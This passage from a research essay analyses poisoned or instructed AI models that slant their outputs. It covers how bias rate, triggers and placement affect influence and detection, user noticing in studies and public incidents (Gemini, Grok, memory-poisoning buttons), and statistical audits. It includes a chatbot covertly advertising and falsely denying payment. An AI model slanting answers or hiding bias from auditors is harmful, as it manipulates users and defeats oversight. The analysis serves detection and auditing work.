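Influence is also limited when few people are left to persuade. Experiments with search engines and simulated assistants show this most clearly, though their results look larger than those of other experiments partly because of how the researchers calculate them. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all*, researchers showed people search results that favoured one side of the debate over whether sexual orientation is inborn or chosen. The number of people who chose the favoured side rose from 135 to 159, reported as an increase of 17.8 percent over the starting number. If only 50 people had favoured that side at the start, the same rise of 24 people would have been an increase of 48 percent.

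In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, researchers exposed 318 people to three rounds of biased responses about an election. Their measure of the shift in voting preferences reached 72.1 percent after the first round, 91.2 percent after the second and 98.6 percent after the third, so the second round added 19.1 points and the third only 7.4. If real users behave like this, raising the bias rate adds less and less influence over frequent users but can still shift occasional users. The researchers describe these as the largest shifts they had seen in 12 years of such experiments, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* reports that the same researchers' original search experiments, with 4,556 participants, shifted between 20 and 80 percent of undecided voters. People without a settled view are presumably the easiest to influence.

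Saturation can also happen before the attack begins. On the topics that liberals usually support, Fisher and colleagues' liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one had already made participants more liberal.

Distrust matters most to the supposed trade-off because it could make a very frequent bias less influential than a rarer one. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of distrust on 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation. Some participants first read a warning that its training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from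 that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the warning it still fell by 0.86 points, a 28 percent reduction in influence (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40 percent). People who read the warning wrote more and argued more. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that participants who recognised their chatbot's bias resisted it better, although their sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

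Being warned by a researcher differs from discovering a bias oneself, and ChatGPT was arguing for a position it could support with evidence, so a user who catches a chatbot promoting a brand might react more strongly. Still, if distrust removes only about a quarter of the influence, it gives an attacker little reason to avoid notice. The stronger reason would be that users leave, complain or alert the developer, which reduces the number of exposures rather than the effect of each one. There is some evidence that users would leave, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warning made people less willing to use AI in this way again.

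### Nobody has measured the low rates

To measure how much influence is lost at a low bias rate, researchers would have to give different groups of people different shares of biased outputs and compare the effects. Several experiments have used designs close to this.

Kay and colleagues varied the share of women across its full range, but they summarised the results with one straight line. On a straight line, going from no women to one in eight has the same effect as going from seven in eight to all eight, so it can't show whether there is a threshold below which people ignore the pictures. Vlasceanu and Amodio compared only two shares of men in each experiment, 90 and 50 percent in one and 90 and 30 percent in another. In the second, the mostly female sets made people think of the profession as more female. *An Image of Society* (2021) also varied the proportions of women and people of colour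 in search results, and found that both affected how people experienced them.

Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, asked people to pick two character traits to describe a stranger's face, with AI recommendations to help them. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotypical than before, and those that contradicted the stereotypes eliminated or reversed the bias. Some groups saw two traits that matched or contradicted a stereotype, while others saw one such trait and one neutral trait. Every recommendation was therefore biased, so the experiment compared two intensities of bias at a bias rate of 100 percent, rather than bias rates of 100 and 50 percent.

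The best hint about lower rates comes from a part of Glickman and Sharot's experiment designed to test whether people trust AI more than they trust other people. The researchers showed some participants the AI's judgements of the faces and others the judgements of human volunteers, who answered "more sad" only about 55 percent of the time. They also told some participants the truth about the source and misled the rest. The table shows how far each group of 50 moved towards "more sad", in percentage points from its own starting level.

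| Source of the answers | Share "more sad" | Participants told it was AI | Participants told it was a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | about 65% | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Human volunteers | about 55% | 2.5 | 0.9 (not significant) |

The correct share was 50 percent, so the AI's answers exceeded it by about 15 points and the volunteers' by about 5. Among participants who believed they were seeing an AI, even the smaller excess had a detectable effect, and the excess three times as large had about two and a half times the effect, roughly as the simple model predicts. But the volunteers' answers were also less consistent than the AI's, which may have made them less convincing, and judging faces in half a second is very different from forming a political opinion.

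The lower end of the trade-off is therefore unmeasured for the kinds of bias an attacker would want to inject. One obstacle is sample size, since an experiment with two equal groups needs roughly 15.7/d² people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size d. The liberal summaries had a d of 0.28, which requires about 200 people per group. If slanting only a fifth of the summaries had a fifth of the effect, d would be 0.056, and each group would need about 5,000 people.

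The effect on users might also fall faster than the rate of biased answers. If a user reads one slanted summary and four ordinary ones, the ordinary ones may correct the slanted one, whereas participants in the published experiments seldom saw the other side. But people might trust a slanted answer more if it comes from a model that usually seems fair. These two possibilities would shift the minimum rate needed to influence people in opposite directions.

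### When one output is enough

Some harms don't need to build up. A poisoned model could give a user a link to a malicious site, a piece of code with a security hole or a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the user needs to act on it only once. The expected number of harmful incidents is

N × r × q × p₁ × h

where h is the chance that a user who receives the harmful content comes to harm.

If the million users in the earlier example each made 10 relevant requests a year, a rate of 0.1 percent would produce 10,000 malicious links a year. If one recipient in twenty followed the link and lost money, there would be 500 incidents. A political slant with a lift of 0.1 percent would reach the average user once in a hundred years. Even if each slanted summary moved opinion by 0.2 points, as the liberal ones did, the average shift after a year would be 0.002 points.

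A tester also can't tell much about the size of the damage from the rate. One stolen password might give access to a photo collection or to a hospital's network, and counting outputs doesn't distinguish the two. For such harms, a low rate is less reassuring than it might be for a mild slant.

Product recommendations can belong to either group. A brand name that keeps appearing in answers about other things may slowly become familiar. But someone who asks which laptop to buy and orders the first one listed has decided after a single exposure. If 30 percent of such answers put the attacker's brand first, about 30 percent of buyers who follow the advice will buy it, even if they never see the bias again.

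## When do people notice a slanted output?

An attacker who tries to influence many people also gives many people a chance to notice. Noticing can mean seeing that a chatbot keeps naming one brand, judging that its answers favour the brand unfairly, or suspecting that someone arranged it. Far more people see the repeated brand than suspect an arrangement, so the percentage of people who noticed is hard to interpret without knowing what they were asked.

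### Seeing a brand but not an advertisement

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5, with hidden instructions to mention a chosen product subtly and favourably whenever the topic allowed. The slant came from those instructions rather than poisoned data, but a poisoned chatbot's answers might look much the same.

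The 179 participants, all in the United States, each used one of three versions of the chatbot: one without ads, one with unlabelled ads, and one that added a small "Sponsored" link to each answer containing an ad. Each version ran on two models, which made six groups of about 30 people. The researchers told participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning a trip or drafting a cover letter, and typically sent 20 requests.

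Participants first rated how credible, helpful and neutral the chatbot was. They then answered open questions, including whether it had mentioned any products or brands and whether they had noticed a "sponsored" button. The researchers waited until after these questions to bring up advertising and ask participants whether they felt the chatbot had been marketing to them.

In the four groups that received advertisements, between 66.7 and 87.5 percent of participants said they had noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Even in the groups with labels, about half said they hadn't noticed the label, and no more than four people clicked on it. The question about brands tells people what to think back to, so it doesn't quite test what they would notice casually. It also doesn't distinguish advertisements from the brands that an ordinary chatbot mentions. Because the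 groups were so small, each percentage could easily be 15 points off.

Participants who noticed the brands often had an innocent explanation for them. One saw the learning sites Coursera and LinkedIn but assumed the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. Another, who was writing a story, noticed Marvel in it and thought it was relevant. Some took links to advertisers' websites for references, which made the chatbot seem better informed.

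People who objected often did so because a product kept coming up or didn't belong. One participant pointed out that the chatbot had mentioned the brand Vital Choice for the third time and asked if it was a "spokesbot". Others complained about products in their cover letters, and one draft praised the design website Canva. Nearly all participants had used ChatGPT, so they could also compare the chatbot with what they were used to. One called the advertising fairly obvious because most chatbots don't do it.

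Asking the chatbot didn't always resolve people's suspicions. One participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise, was told no, and later complained that it had lied.

The bias rate in this experiment depends on which requests are counted. The software was set to advertise in every answer even remotely relevant to the assigned product. But when Tang and colleagues ran it on 1,000 real requests from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, only 433 answers mentioned the product. The software therefore advertised in nearly every answer on a suitable topic, but in well under half of answers overall. Tang and colleagues expected a chatbot that advertised less often to be less intrusive and harder to detect, but they tested only one setting.

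The study didn't measure purchases either, so the evidence on influence is mostly self-reported. Only seven participants clicked any link in the answers, though 27 asked the chatbot more about an advertised product. People who received unlabelled advertisements from GPT-4o rated it as more credible and helpful than people who used GPT-4o without advertisements. Labelling the advertisements lowered those ratings. So seeing the brand did the advertiser little harm as long as people didn't think it was advertising.

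### Where the slant sits in an answer

A product can appear in every answer and still be easy to miss. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this depends on where the product appears. They matched each of 258 conversations with an advertisement and inserted the advertisement in one of four places: before the chatbot's answer, early in it, late in it or after it, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. People compared the versions two at a time and said, among other things, which one made the advertisement easier to notice, which advertisement they would be more likely to click, and which version they preferred overall.

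Ai and colleagues turned these comparisons into a score for each position, with the four scores adding up to 1. If two positions have scores v₁ and v₂, the first should win about v₁/(v₁ + v₂) of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. Four equally good positions would each score 0.25.

| Position | Easier to notice, no label | Easier to notice, labelled | More likely to click, no label | Preferred overall, no label |
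|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.802 | 0.605 | 0.288 | 0.132 |
| Early in the answer | 0.046 | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.234 |
| Late in the answer | 0.017 | 0.105 | 0.199 | 0.352 |
| After the answer | 0.136 | 0.091 | 0.325 | 0.281 |

People would judge an unlabelled advertisement before the answer easier to notice than one late in the answer in about 98 percent of decided comparisons. With labels, this falls to about 85 percent, because a label draws attention to an advertisement in the middle of the text. People generally disliked conspicuous advertisements. When they chose a winner on both noticeability and overall preference, they preferred the version with the more noticeable unlabelled advertisement only 30 percent of the time.

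An advertisement after the answer would beat one late in the answer, the least noticeable position, in about 62 percent of decided comparisons for clicks. It also scored slightly higher for clicks than an advertisement before the answer, the most noticeable position. In a statistical model of the choices, overall preference and visibility both predicted clicks, but overall preference was the stronger predictor.

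Within a single answer, there is a trade-off between visibility and effect, but it isn't a simple one. These results come from people who were looking for the advertisement, and their judgements counted only if they identified its text correctly. The scores rank positions by how easily such people find an advertisement, but don't measure what share of ordinary users would notice it. A position that looks obvious next to another version might go unnoticed when a user sees only one.

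### A writing assistant that argues one side

A political slant contains no brand name that would reveal it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had given the language model behind it, GPT-3, hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

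Unusually, the experiment measured both how often the assistant's suggestions were biased and whether people noticed. Independent judges found that 86 percent of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side and 8 percent were balanced. When the assistant completed a sentence the participant had begun, 62 percent of its suggestions took that side.

Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Among those whose view matched the assistant's, 10 percent disagreed, compared with 30 percent of those whose view it contradicted. More than half of the latter group still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. When the researchers asked what the study was about, only about 14 percent of participants mentioned the assistant's effect on people's opinions.

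These figures are imprecise. The question doesn't allow for someone who might think an argument one-sided but reasonable. The people who wrote alone had no assistant to judge, so nobody knows how many would have called a fair assistant unbalanced. The researchers also asked participants about their earlier views on social media only at the end, when the assistant had already slightly changed what they reported. Even so, a bias rate of 86 percent evidently doesn't guarantee that most users will notice.

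The slant may have been hard to notice partly because the researchers set the assistant to produce varied text. One suggestion might mention keeping up with distant friends and the next small businesses. Recognising a slant across such suggestions takes more thought than recognising a brand name. Participants were also busy writing, and those who agreed with the assistant could take its suggestions as a sign that it had understood them.

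The slant still shifted people's opinions. In a later survey question, 45 percent of the people whose assistant praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The shifts had a Cohen's d of 0.22 for the assistant that praised social media and 0.19 for the one that criticised it, slightly smaller than the effect of the liberal historical summaries. Most participants didn't think the assistant had affected their argument. About 20 percent of those it contradicted and 34 percent of those it agreed with thought it had.

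People notice a slant more readily when it goes against their views, so the people a political attacker most needs to persuade are also the most likely to object. An average across all users would obscure this. If nine tenths of users agreed with the slant, these figures would imply that only 12 percent of all users noticed it, but 30 percent of those who disagreed with it did.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the idea again in two experiments with 2,582 people and a wider set of issues. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and a majority were unaware of the bias and its influence. The assistant had more effect than the same suggestions shown as ordinary text, which suggests that writing with the assistant adds to the influence. But according to Scientific American, attitudes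 also shifted among people who used none of the suggested words, so this isn't the whole explanation.

The case for a moderate bias rate assumes that the attacker loses influence when people notice the bias. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested something close to this by warning some participants about the bias before they wrote and telling others right after. Neither approach reduced the shift in participants' views. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* quotes Williams-Ceci as being very surprised that the advance warning failed.

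Other warnings have worked. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which people did a classification task with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. In two experiments, people who were warned followed the AI's biased advice less often and were less likely to start making the same mistakes themselves. In a third, warned people still followed wrong advice while the AI was helping them, but they were less likely to repeat the error when they later worked alone.

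The results may differ because someone who classifies an item can check the evidence and find that the AI is wrong, whereas a one-sided argument about social media may contain nothing false. DiGiuseppe and Robison found an effect between these two: warning people that ChatGPT was politically biased removed about a quarter of its influence. In all three studies, researchers told people about the bias instead of letting them discover it.

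### One opposing result in a biased list

Epstein and Robertson's 2015 experiments on search results come closest to testing the trade-off directly, because they varied how uniform the bias was and measured both whether people noticed it and how much it influenced them. In each of the first three experiments, 102 Americans used a simulated search engine to read about two candidates in an Australian election. Two thirds saw results ranked in favour of one candidate, and the rest saw a mixed order.

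In the first experiment, every result at the top of the biased list favoured the same candidate. A quarter of the people who saw such a list showed signs of noticing the bias, and the number who would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 48.4 percent. In the second experiment, the researchers put one opposing result in fourth place. Fewer people noticed, and support rose by 63.3 percent. In the third, they moved the opposing result up to third place. Nobody showed signs of noticing, and support rose by 36.7 percent.

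The share of people who noticed the bias fell from a quarter to zero, while influence rose and then fell. The changes in influence are too small to interpret, because only 68 people saw biased lists in each experiment and the difference between 48.4 and 36.7 percent is about four voters. The experiments are good evidence that an opposing result can hide a bias and leave much of its influence intact, but they don't show whether, or by how much, it reduces that influence.

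If one of the six results on a page opposes the candidate, five still favour the candidate, or 83 percent. That is close to the 86 percent of suggestions that took the intended side in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, where most people also failed to notice the slant. The studies differed in nearly everything else, so neither figure sets a threshold for chatbots. But both fit the idea that a slant attracts attention when it has no exceptions, and they give less support to the idea that a bias must be near the middle of the range to go unnoticed.

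Later experiments give a better idea of how many people notice an undisguised list. In the first experiment of *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all*, Epstein and Li used search results about artificial intelligence. Of the 246 people who saw biased results, 38.2 percent noticed the bias. The number who chose the favoured view rose from 124 to 155, which is a 25 percent increase by the researchers' measure but 12.6 percent of those who saw the biased results.

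Epstein and Li counted someone as noticing the bias only if that person brought it up when asked whether anything in the experiment had bothered them. They avoided a direct question because leading questions inflate the number of people who say they noticed. But their method misses anyone who sees a bias and doesn't mind it, which may be especially common among people who already lean towards the favoured side. In the 2015 experiment, "nobody noticed" therefore means only that nobody complained about a bias.

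In a larger national experiment from 2015, with more than 2,000 people, 8.6 percent noticed the bias, and their opinions shifted further on average than those of people who did not. People who read the results closely are probably more likely both to spot the slant and to absorb the arguments, so this does not show that noticing the bias makes people easier to persuade. But it also gives no support to the assumption that people who notice the bias are not influenced by it.

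Later studies have also found that biased rankings influence votes. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a standard version of the experiment with 208 people moved votes by 44.1 percent on the researchers' usual measure. However, many of the replications come from Epstein's own group, whose participants have no firm opinions and use an unfamiliar search engine once. There is much less evidence about how the opposing result affects whether people notice the bias than about how rankings affect votes.

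Someone reading search results also sees several at once and can compare them, while a chatbot user gets one answer now and perhaps another on the same subject next week. An image generator that returns four pictures together is more like a list of search results.

### Why a run of identical outputs stands out

Carlson and Shu (2007) found in *The Rule of Three* that people begin to see a streak when an event happens three times in a row. Two heads in a row look like coincidence, and repetitions after the third add comparatively little to the sense of a streak.

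The 2015 search experiments fit this surprisingly well. Some people noticed the slant when the opposing result was in fourth place, where a reader starting at the top reached it after three favourable results, but nobody noticed when it was in third place, after only two. Two experiments with 68 people each are weak evidence for that comparison, and even with the opposing result in third place, the fourth to sixth results were three favourable ones in a row. The participant who complained about Vital Choice at its third mention is another example, though only an anecdote.

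If three in a row is what people notice, the bias rate determines how soon it happens. For outputs that are independent and show the bias with probability p, the average number of outputs until the first run of three is

1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³

The table gives this number and the chance that a user who receives 20 relevant outputs sees at least one run of three.

| Bias rate | Average outputs until three in a row | Chance of three in a row within 20 outputs |
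|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,110 | 2% |
| 30% | 51 | 31% |
| 50% | 14 | 79% |
| 70% | 6 | 99% |
| 90% | 4 | nearly 100% |
| 100% | 3 | 100% |

An attacker risks detection even at bias rates well below 100 percent. At 50 percent, most users with 20 relevant outputs would have seen a streak of biased ones. If a streak were enough to make people suspicious, a moderate rate would protect an attacker only from people who seldom use the trigger.

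A streak is probably not enough to make people notice a slant, though, because ordinary models produce streaks too. The clean image model in Naseh and colleagues' experiments drew an old person in 44 percent of its pictures for "Chinese" and "eating". At that rate, about two thirds of users would see three pictures of old people in a row within 20 pictures. People get used to such runs, and the next picture may dispel any impression of a slant.

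The calculation also assumes that users remember the outputs as a single series. Tang and colleagues' whole experiment took place within half an hour, but someone who asks a chatbot about laptops in March, June and November may not connect the three answers, especially after asking about hundreds of other things in between. Users also have to recognise the repetition, which is easy with three mentions of Vital Choice but may not happen at all with three cheerful arguments for social media.

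Between the extremes, people have to judge a proportion, which they do less well. In experiments on estimating what share of a whole has some feature, people tend to overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones. Hollands and Dyre (2000), in *Bias in Proportion Judgments*, proposed that these errors arise because people judge a share against familiar reference points, such as none, half and all, and that their estimates are most accurate at those points.

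A bias that appears in every output is easier to notice than one that appears in most, partly because users can recognise it without counting. To tell 60 percent from 75 percent, they have to keep a tally, and the tally means little unless they know the baseline rate. Tang and colleagues' participants had a rough idea of that rate for ChatGPT, but few people have a rough idea of how often an image generator normally depicts presidents as bald.

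### What users noticed in public products

Users quickly spotted a slant in Google's Gemini image generator and xAI's chatbot Grok. Neither case involved poisoned data, but the outputs reached ordinary people rather than participants in an experiment.

In February 2024, users found that Gemini drew people of varied ethnic backgrounds in historically implausible roles, such as German soldiers of the Second World War. They shared the pictures widely, and Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after the feature's launch. Google's Prabhakar Raghavan wrote in a company post that the tuning meant to show a range of people had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range. Raghavan added that users might well want a range for a request such as someone walking a dog.

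The same tendency could therefore pass as normal variety in one picture and look absurd in another, depending on whether it conflicted with the request. People don't question a varied group of dog walkers, however often it appears, but a single picture of a soldier can be enough to make them notice the slant. Naseh and colleagues' attack avoids conflicts with the request by filling in details that the prompt leaves open.

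In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. Users noticed within hours. xAI said that someone had changed the reply bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. In poisoning terms, the bias had very large spillover. A slanted answer to a question about South Africa might have looked like an ordinary opinion, but under a post about sport it seemed wrong even to users who had no other answers to compare it with.

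In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described an attack in which some companies hid instructions behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page with an AI assistant. When a user clicked, the instructions told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. The researchers discovered the practice by examining the links that carried the instructions, not from user complaints about slanted answers. Users who later asked for a recommendation would get one on the subject they had asked about, so they had little reason to question it.

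None of the three companies gave a bias rate in its explanation, so we can't tell directly from these cases how much the rate mattered. Grok's replies were certainly frequent enough for many people to see them within a day. But the irrelevance of the replies explains more of the contrast between the cases, because even a single reply about South Africa looks odd under a post about sport, while a relevant recommendation can recur without seeming out of place. The complaints about products in cover letters also support this explanation.

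Sharing matters as well. Grok posted its replies in public, and Gemini's pictures were easy to pass on. Suppose each of N users has a small chance v of both noticing the bias and posting about it. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − v)ᴺ

With a million users and a v of one in 100,000, about ten people would post, and the chance that nobody did would be less than one in 20,000. Other users can then repeat the request and compare results, so together they have roughly the series of outputs that no single user had. A bias that 99 percent of people overlook may still become public very quickly if the few who notice it can show others what they saw.

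A slanted output is harder to confirm when it comes from instructions stored in one person's assistant. If the assistant recommends a company only to people who clicked a certain button, a user may post a suspicious answer that nobody else can reproduce. A rare trigger has a similar effect, because other people may leave out the word that activates the bias. Poisoning a model with a common trigger protects the attacker less, because every user has the same slanted model and can confirm someone else's report.

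People who notice a slanted output can also be wrong about its cause. OpenAI removed promotional content from ChatGPT after users objected to what looked like advertising, although nobody had paid for it, according to AdExchanger's *Can AI chatbots run ads without losing consumer trust*. A developer who receives a complaint about a poisoned model might mistakenly attribute the slant to ordinary training data and never look for an attacker.

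Cases like Gemini and Grok are also a biased sample, because they became known when people noticed them. The sample would miss slants that stayed on topic and never produced an output strange enough to screenshot, unless someone found them another way, as Microsoft's researchers did.

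## How many outputs does it take to reveal a bias statistically?

Users mostly judge outputs one at a time and seldom count how often a feature appears. A tester can send many requests that contain a suspected trigger, count how many outputs show the feature, and compare that rate with the baseline rate. This can reveal a bias even if no single output looks strange. The number of outputs needed depends mainly on how far the bias rate is from the baseline rate and whether the tester knows which trigger to try.

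### The evidence in one output

Suppose a tester knows that an image generator is either clean or poisoned, and knows how often each kind of model produces the biased feature. In Naseh and colleagues' main test, the clean model drew a dark-skinned doctor in 18.2 percent of pictures for prompts with "doctor" and "reading", and the poisoned model did so in 80.8 percent. A picture with this feature is therefore 80.8/18.2, or about 4.4, times as likely if the model is poisoned as if it is clean, a number called the likelihood ratio. A picture without the feature has a likelihood ratio of 19.2/81.8, or about 0.23, so it is evidence that the model is clean.

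If the pictures are independent, the tester can multiply their ratios. A tester who starts with even odds and sees three dark-skinned doctors in a row then has odds of about 87 to 1 that the model is poisoned. If a fourth picture is an exception, the odds fall to about 21 to 1.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to calculate the average evidence per output. If the model is poisoned, with bias rate p₁ and baseline rate p₀, the average is

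D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (Jamieson, Haas and Recht, 2016) gives this formula for yes/no outcomes. For the dark-skinned doctor, D is about 0.93. Going from even odds to 20 to 1 takes total evidence of ln 20, or about 3.0, so the tester needs roughly 3.0/0.93 = 3.2 pictures. In practice, the tester can only draw whole pictures, and chance matters a lot in such a small sample. The tester would reach 20 to 1 by the third picture about 53 percent of the time and by the fourth about 83 percent.

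The bias toward drawing an old Chinese person is much harder to detect. For prompts with "Chinese" and "eating", the clean model drew an old Chinese person in 43.9 percent of pictures, and the poisoned model did so in 68.8 percent. D is about 0.13, so it takes about 24 pictures to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1.

Most models are presumably clean, so even odds are too high a starting point. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, the tester would start with odds of 999 to 1 against poisoning and would need a likelihood ratio of about 20,000 to reach 20 to 1 in favour. Because the likelihood ratios from separate pictures multiply, this takes only 3.3 times as many pictures as starting from even odds, or about 11 for the doctor and 79 for the old person.

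A likelihood ratio also limits false alarms without any assumption about how many models are poisoned. If the model is clean, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because otherwise quitting at $20 would be profitable on average. A tester can check the ratio after every output, stop as soon as it reaches 20, and still accuse at most 5 percent of clean models. Repeating an ordinary 5 percent test after every output would raise far more false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the same kind of threshold for monitoring a language model while it works through a task.

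A real tester seldom knows p₁. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that works without it. The test sends the same prompts to a baseline model and the suspect model, and scores both sets of outputs. A small neural network learns from earlier batches how the scores differ and bets that the next batch will differ in the same way.

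Richter and colleagues tried the test on three language models whose safety training they had partly undone, using a toxicity score. They made ten altered versions of each model. With up to 2,000 outputs per run, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time, with a false alarm rate below 5 percent. It generally needed hundreds of prompts, partly because it had to learn what to detect, and processed them in batches of 100.

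### Going from a high rate to 100 percent

We can use the same formula to test whether a bias rate near 100 percent is especially revealing. If every output shows the feature, D is ln(1/p₀). The table shows roughly how many pictures it takes to go from even odds to 20 to 1, both at the published bias rates from Naseh and colleagues' main test and at a rate of 100 percent.

| Target feature | Published bias rate | Evidence per picture (D) | Pictures at published rate | Pictures at 100% |
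|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female professor | 68.5% | 1.09 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Dark-skinned doctor | 80.8% | 0.93 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Bald president in a red tie | 64.6% | 0.77 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Einstein in a top hat | 47.4% | 0.61 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Yellow wall | 50.2% | 0.38 | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| Old Chinese person | 68.8% | 0.13 | 23.8 | 3.6 |

If the poisoned model drew dark-skinned doctors 100 percent of the time instead of 80.8 percent, a tester would need only one or two fewer pictures to detect the bias. The clean model seldom draws Einstein in a top hat, so a tester needs only about five pictures to detect that bias, even though the poisoned model draws the hat less than half the time.

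The reduction is much larger for the old Chinese person, at about 20 pictures. Most of it comes from moving further from the baseline rather than from reaching complete uniformity, since the tester would already need only about 6 pictures at a bias rate of 90 percent.

Naseh and colleagues observed a rate of 100 percent for both the doctor and the old Chinese person when they generated 1,000 pictures from a single prompt for each. They didn't report the clean model's rate for those prompts, so the table uses the average baseline from the main test.

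A mid-range bias rate therefore offers an attacker little protection against a tester who knows the baseline and the trigger. If showing the bias 100 percent of the time is especially dangerous for an attacker, the reason must be how people perceive uniformity, such as how readily they see streaks.

Uniform outputs are also informative to a user who doesn't know the baseline. If 20 out of 20 pictures show a feature, the user can rule out any underlying rate below about 86 percent at the 5 percent significance level. If 14 do, the user can rule out only rates below about 50 percent. Someone who vaguely expects the feature to be "fairly common" might find the uniform series suspicious but have no reason to question the mixed one.

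Testers shouldn't assume that an injected bias always appears, though. If they did, a single output without it would have a likelihood ratio of zero and would rule out the bias, however many biased outputs came before.

### Choosing the sample size in advance

Testers who have to buy outputs or plan an audit usually want to fix the number beforehand. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from a statistics handbook by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a formula for comparing a rate with a known baseline:

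n = ((z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

The constants z₁ and z₂ depend on the error rates the tester accepts. z₁ is 1.96 for a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, counting deviations in either direction, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real bias. The square roots measure how much individual outputs vary by chance, and the denominator is the lift.

For the old Chinese person, the formula gives about 30 pictures, enough for an 80 percent chance of detection in one planned test. The 24 above is slightly lower because it is a rough average for a tester who can stop at any time. An optional correction for counts being whole numbers adds about four pictures.

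The formula is unreliable for very small samples. It gives a sample size of three pictures for the dark-skinned doctor, but another page of NIST's handbook recommends a sample large enough to expect at least five outputs with the feature and five without it under the baseline. With a baseline of 18.2 percent, that requires at least 28 pictures. An exact calculation shows that a tester needs only four if they flag the model when at least three show a dark-skinned doctor. This rule flags the poisoned model 83 percent of the time and a clean one 2 percent of the time.

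Halving the lift roughly quadruples the number of outputs needed, because the formula squares the lift. The next table uses the old person's baseline of 43.9 percent. The columns for more than one feature apply a correction explained below.

| Lift (points) | Outputs for 1 feature | Outputs for 1,000 features | Outputs for 1 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.9 | 30 | 93 | 155 |
| 10 | 190 | 590 | 980 |
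| 5 | 780 | 2,400 | 3,900 |
| 1 | 19,400 | 59,100 | 97,600 |

An audit of 30 outputs that finds nothing is therefore fairly good evidence against a lift of 25 points on the tested trigger, but almost no evidence against a lift of 5 points. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which concerns tests of a model's internal activity, recommends choosing the smallest effect of interest before an audit and calculating the sample size needed to detect it. If the sample was too small, the auditor should report a negative result as underpowered. The same advice makes sense for audits that count outputs.

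### Unknown features are cheap, unknown triggers are expensive

A tester may know that "Chinese" and "eating" could be a trigger without knowing which bias to look for in the pictures. It might concern age, clothes, furniture or the weather, so the tester can list 1,000 features and check each picture for all of them.

Testing 1,000 features at a 5 percent false alarm rate each would make a clean model appear to have about 50 biases. The Bonferroni correction limits this by dividing the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. Each test may then give a false alarm only 0.005 percent of the time, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent. In the formula, z₁ rises from 1.96 to 4.06, and the required number of pictures for the old person rises from about 30 to 93.

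Searching for 1,000 times as many features thus takes only about three times as many pictures. Under a bell curve, deviations become rare very quickly as they get larger, so a slightly higher threshold eliminates many false alarms. Geneticists depend on this when they test a million points in the genome at once. Lazzeroni and Ray (2010), in *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests*, calculated that, at 80 percent power, 1,000 tests require 3.06 times the sample of a single test, and a million require 5.06 times. Going from one million tests to ten million adds only 13 percent to the sample.

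The tester still needs a baseline rate for every feature, and a person or program must inspect the pictures. The correction must also cover every feature the tester would have treated as a possible bias. A tester who notices many yellow walls in the pictures and then tests only for yellow walls has in effect searched a long list of features without correcting for it.

A tester can check one output for thousands of features, but that output tests only the words in its own prompt. A picture of a doctor reading, for example, doesn't show what the model does when the prompt mentions a president writing. The tester therefore needs new outputs for each candidate trigger.

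The 1,000 common words that Naseh and colleagues considered form 499,500 pairs. A tester looking for one feature with the old person's rates would need about 148 pictures per pair after correcting for the number of pairs, or 74 million in total. If the feature were unknown too, and the tester checked 1,000 possible features, the total would rise by about 40 percent, to about 104 million. Not knowing the trigger has a much larger effect, multiplying the number of pictures needed by more than a million.

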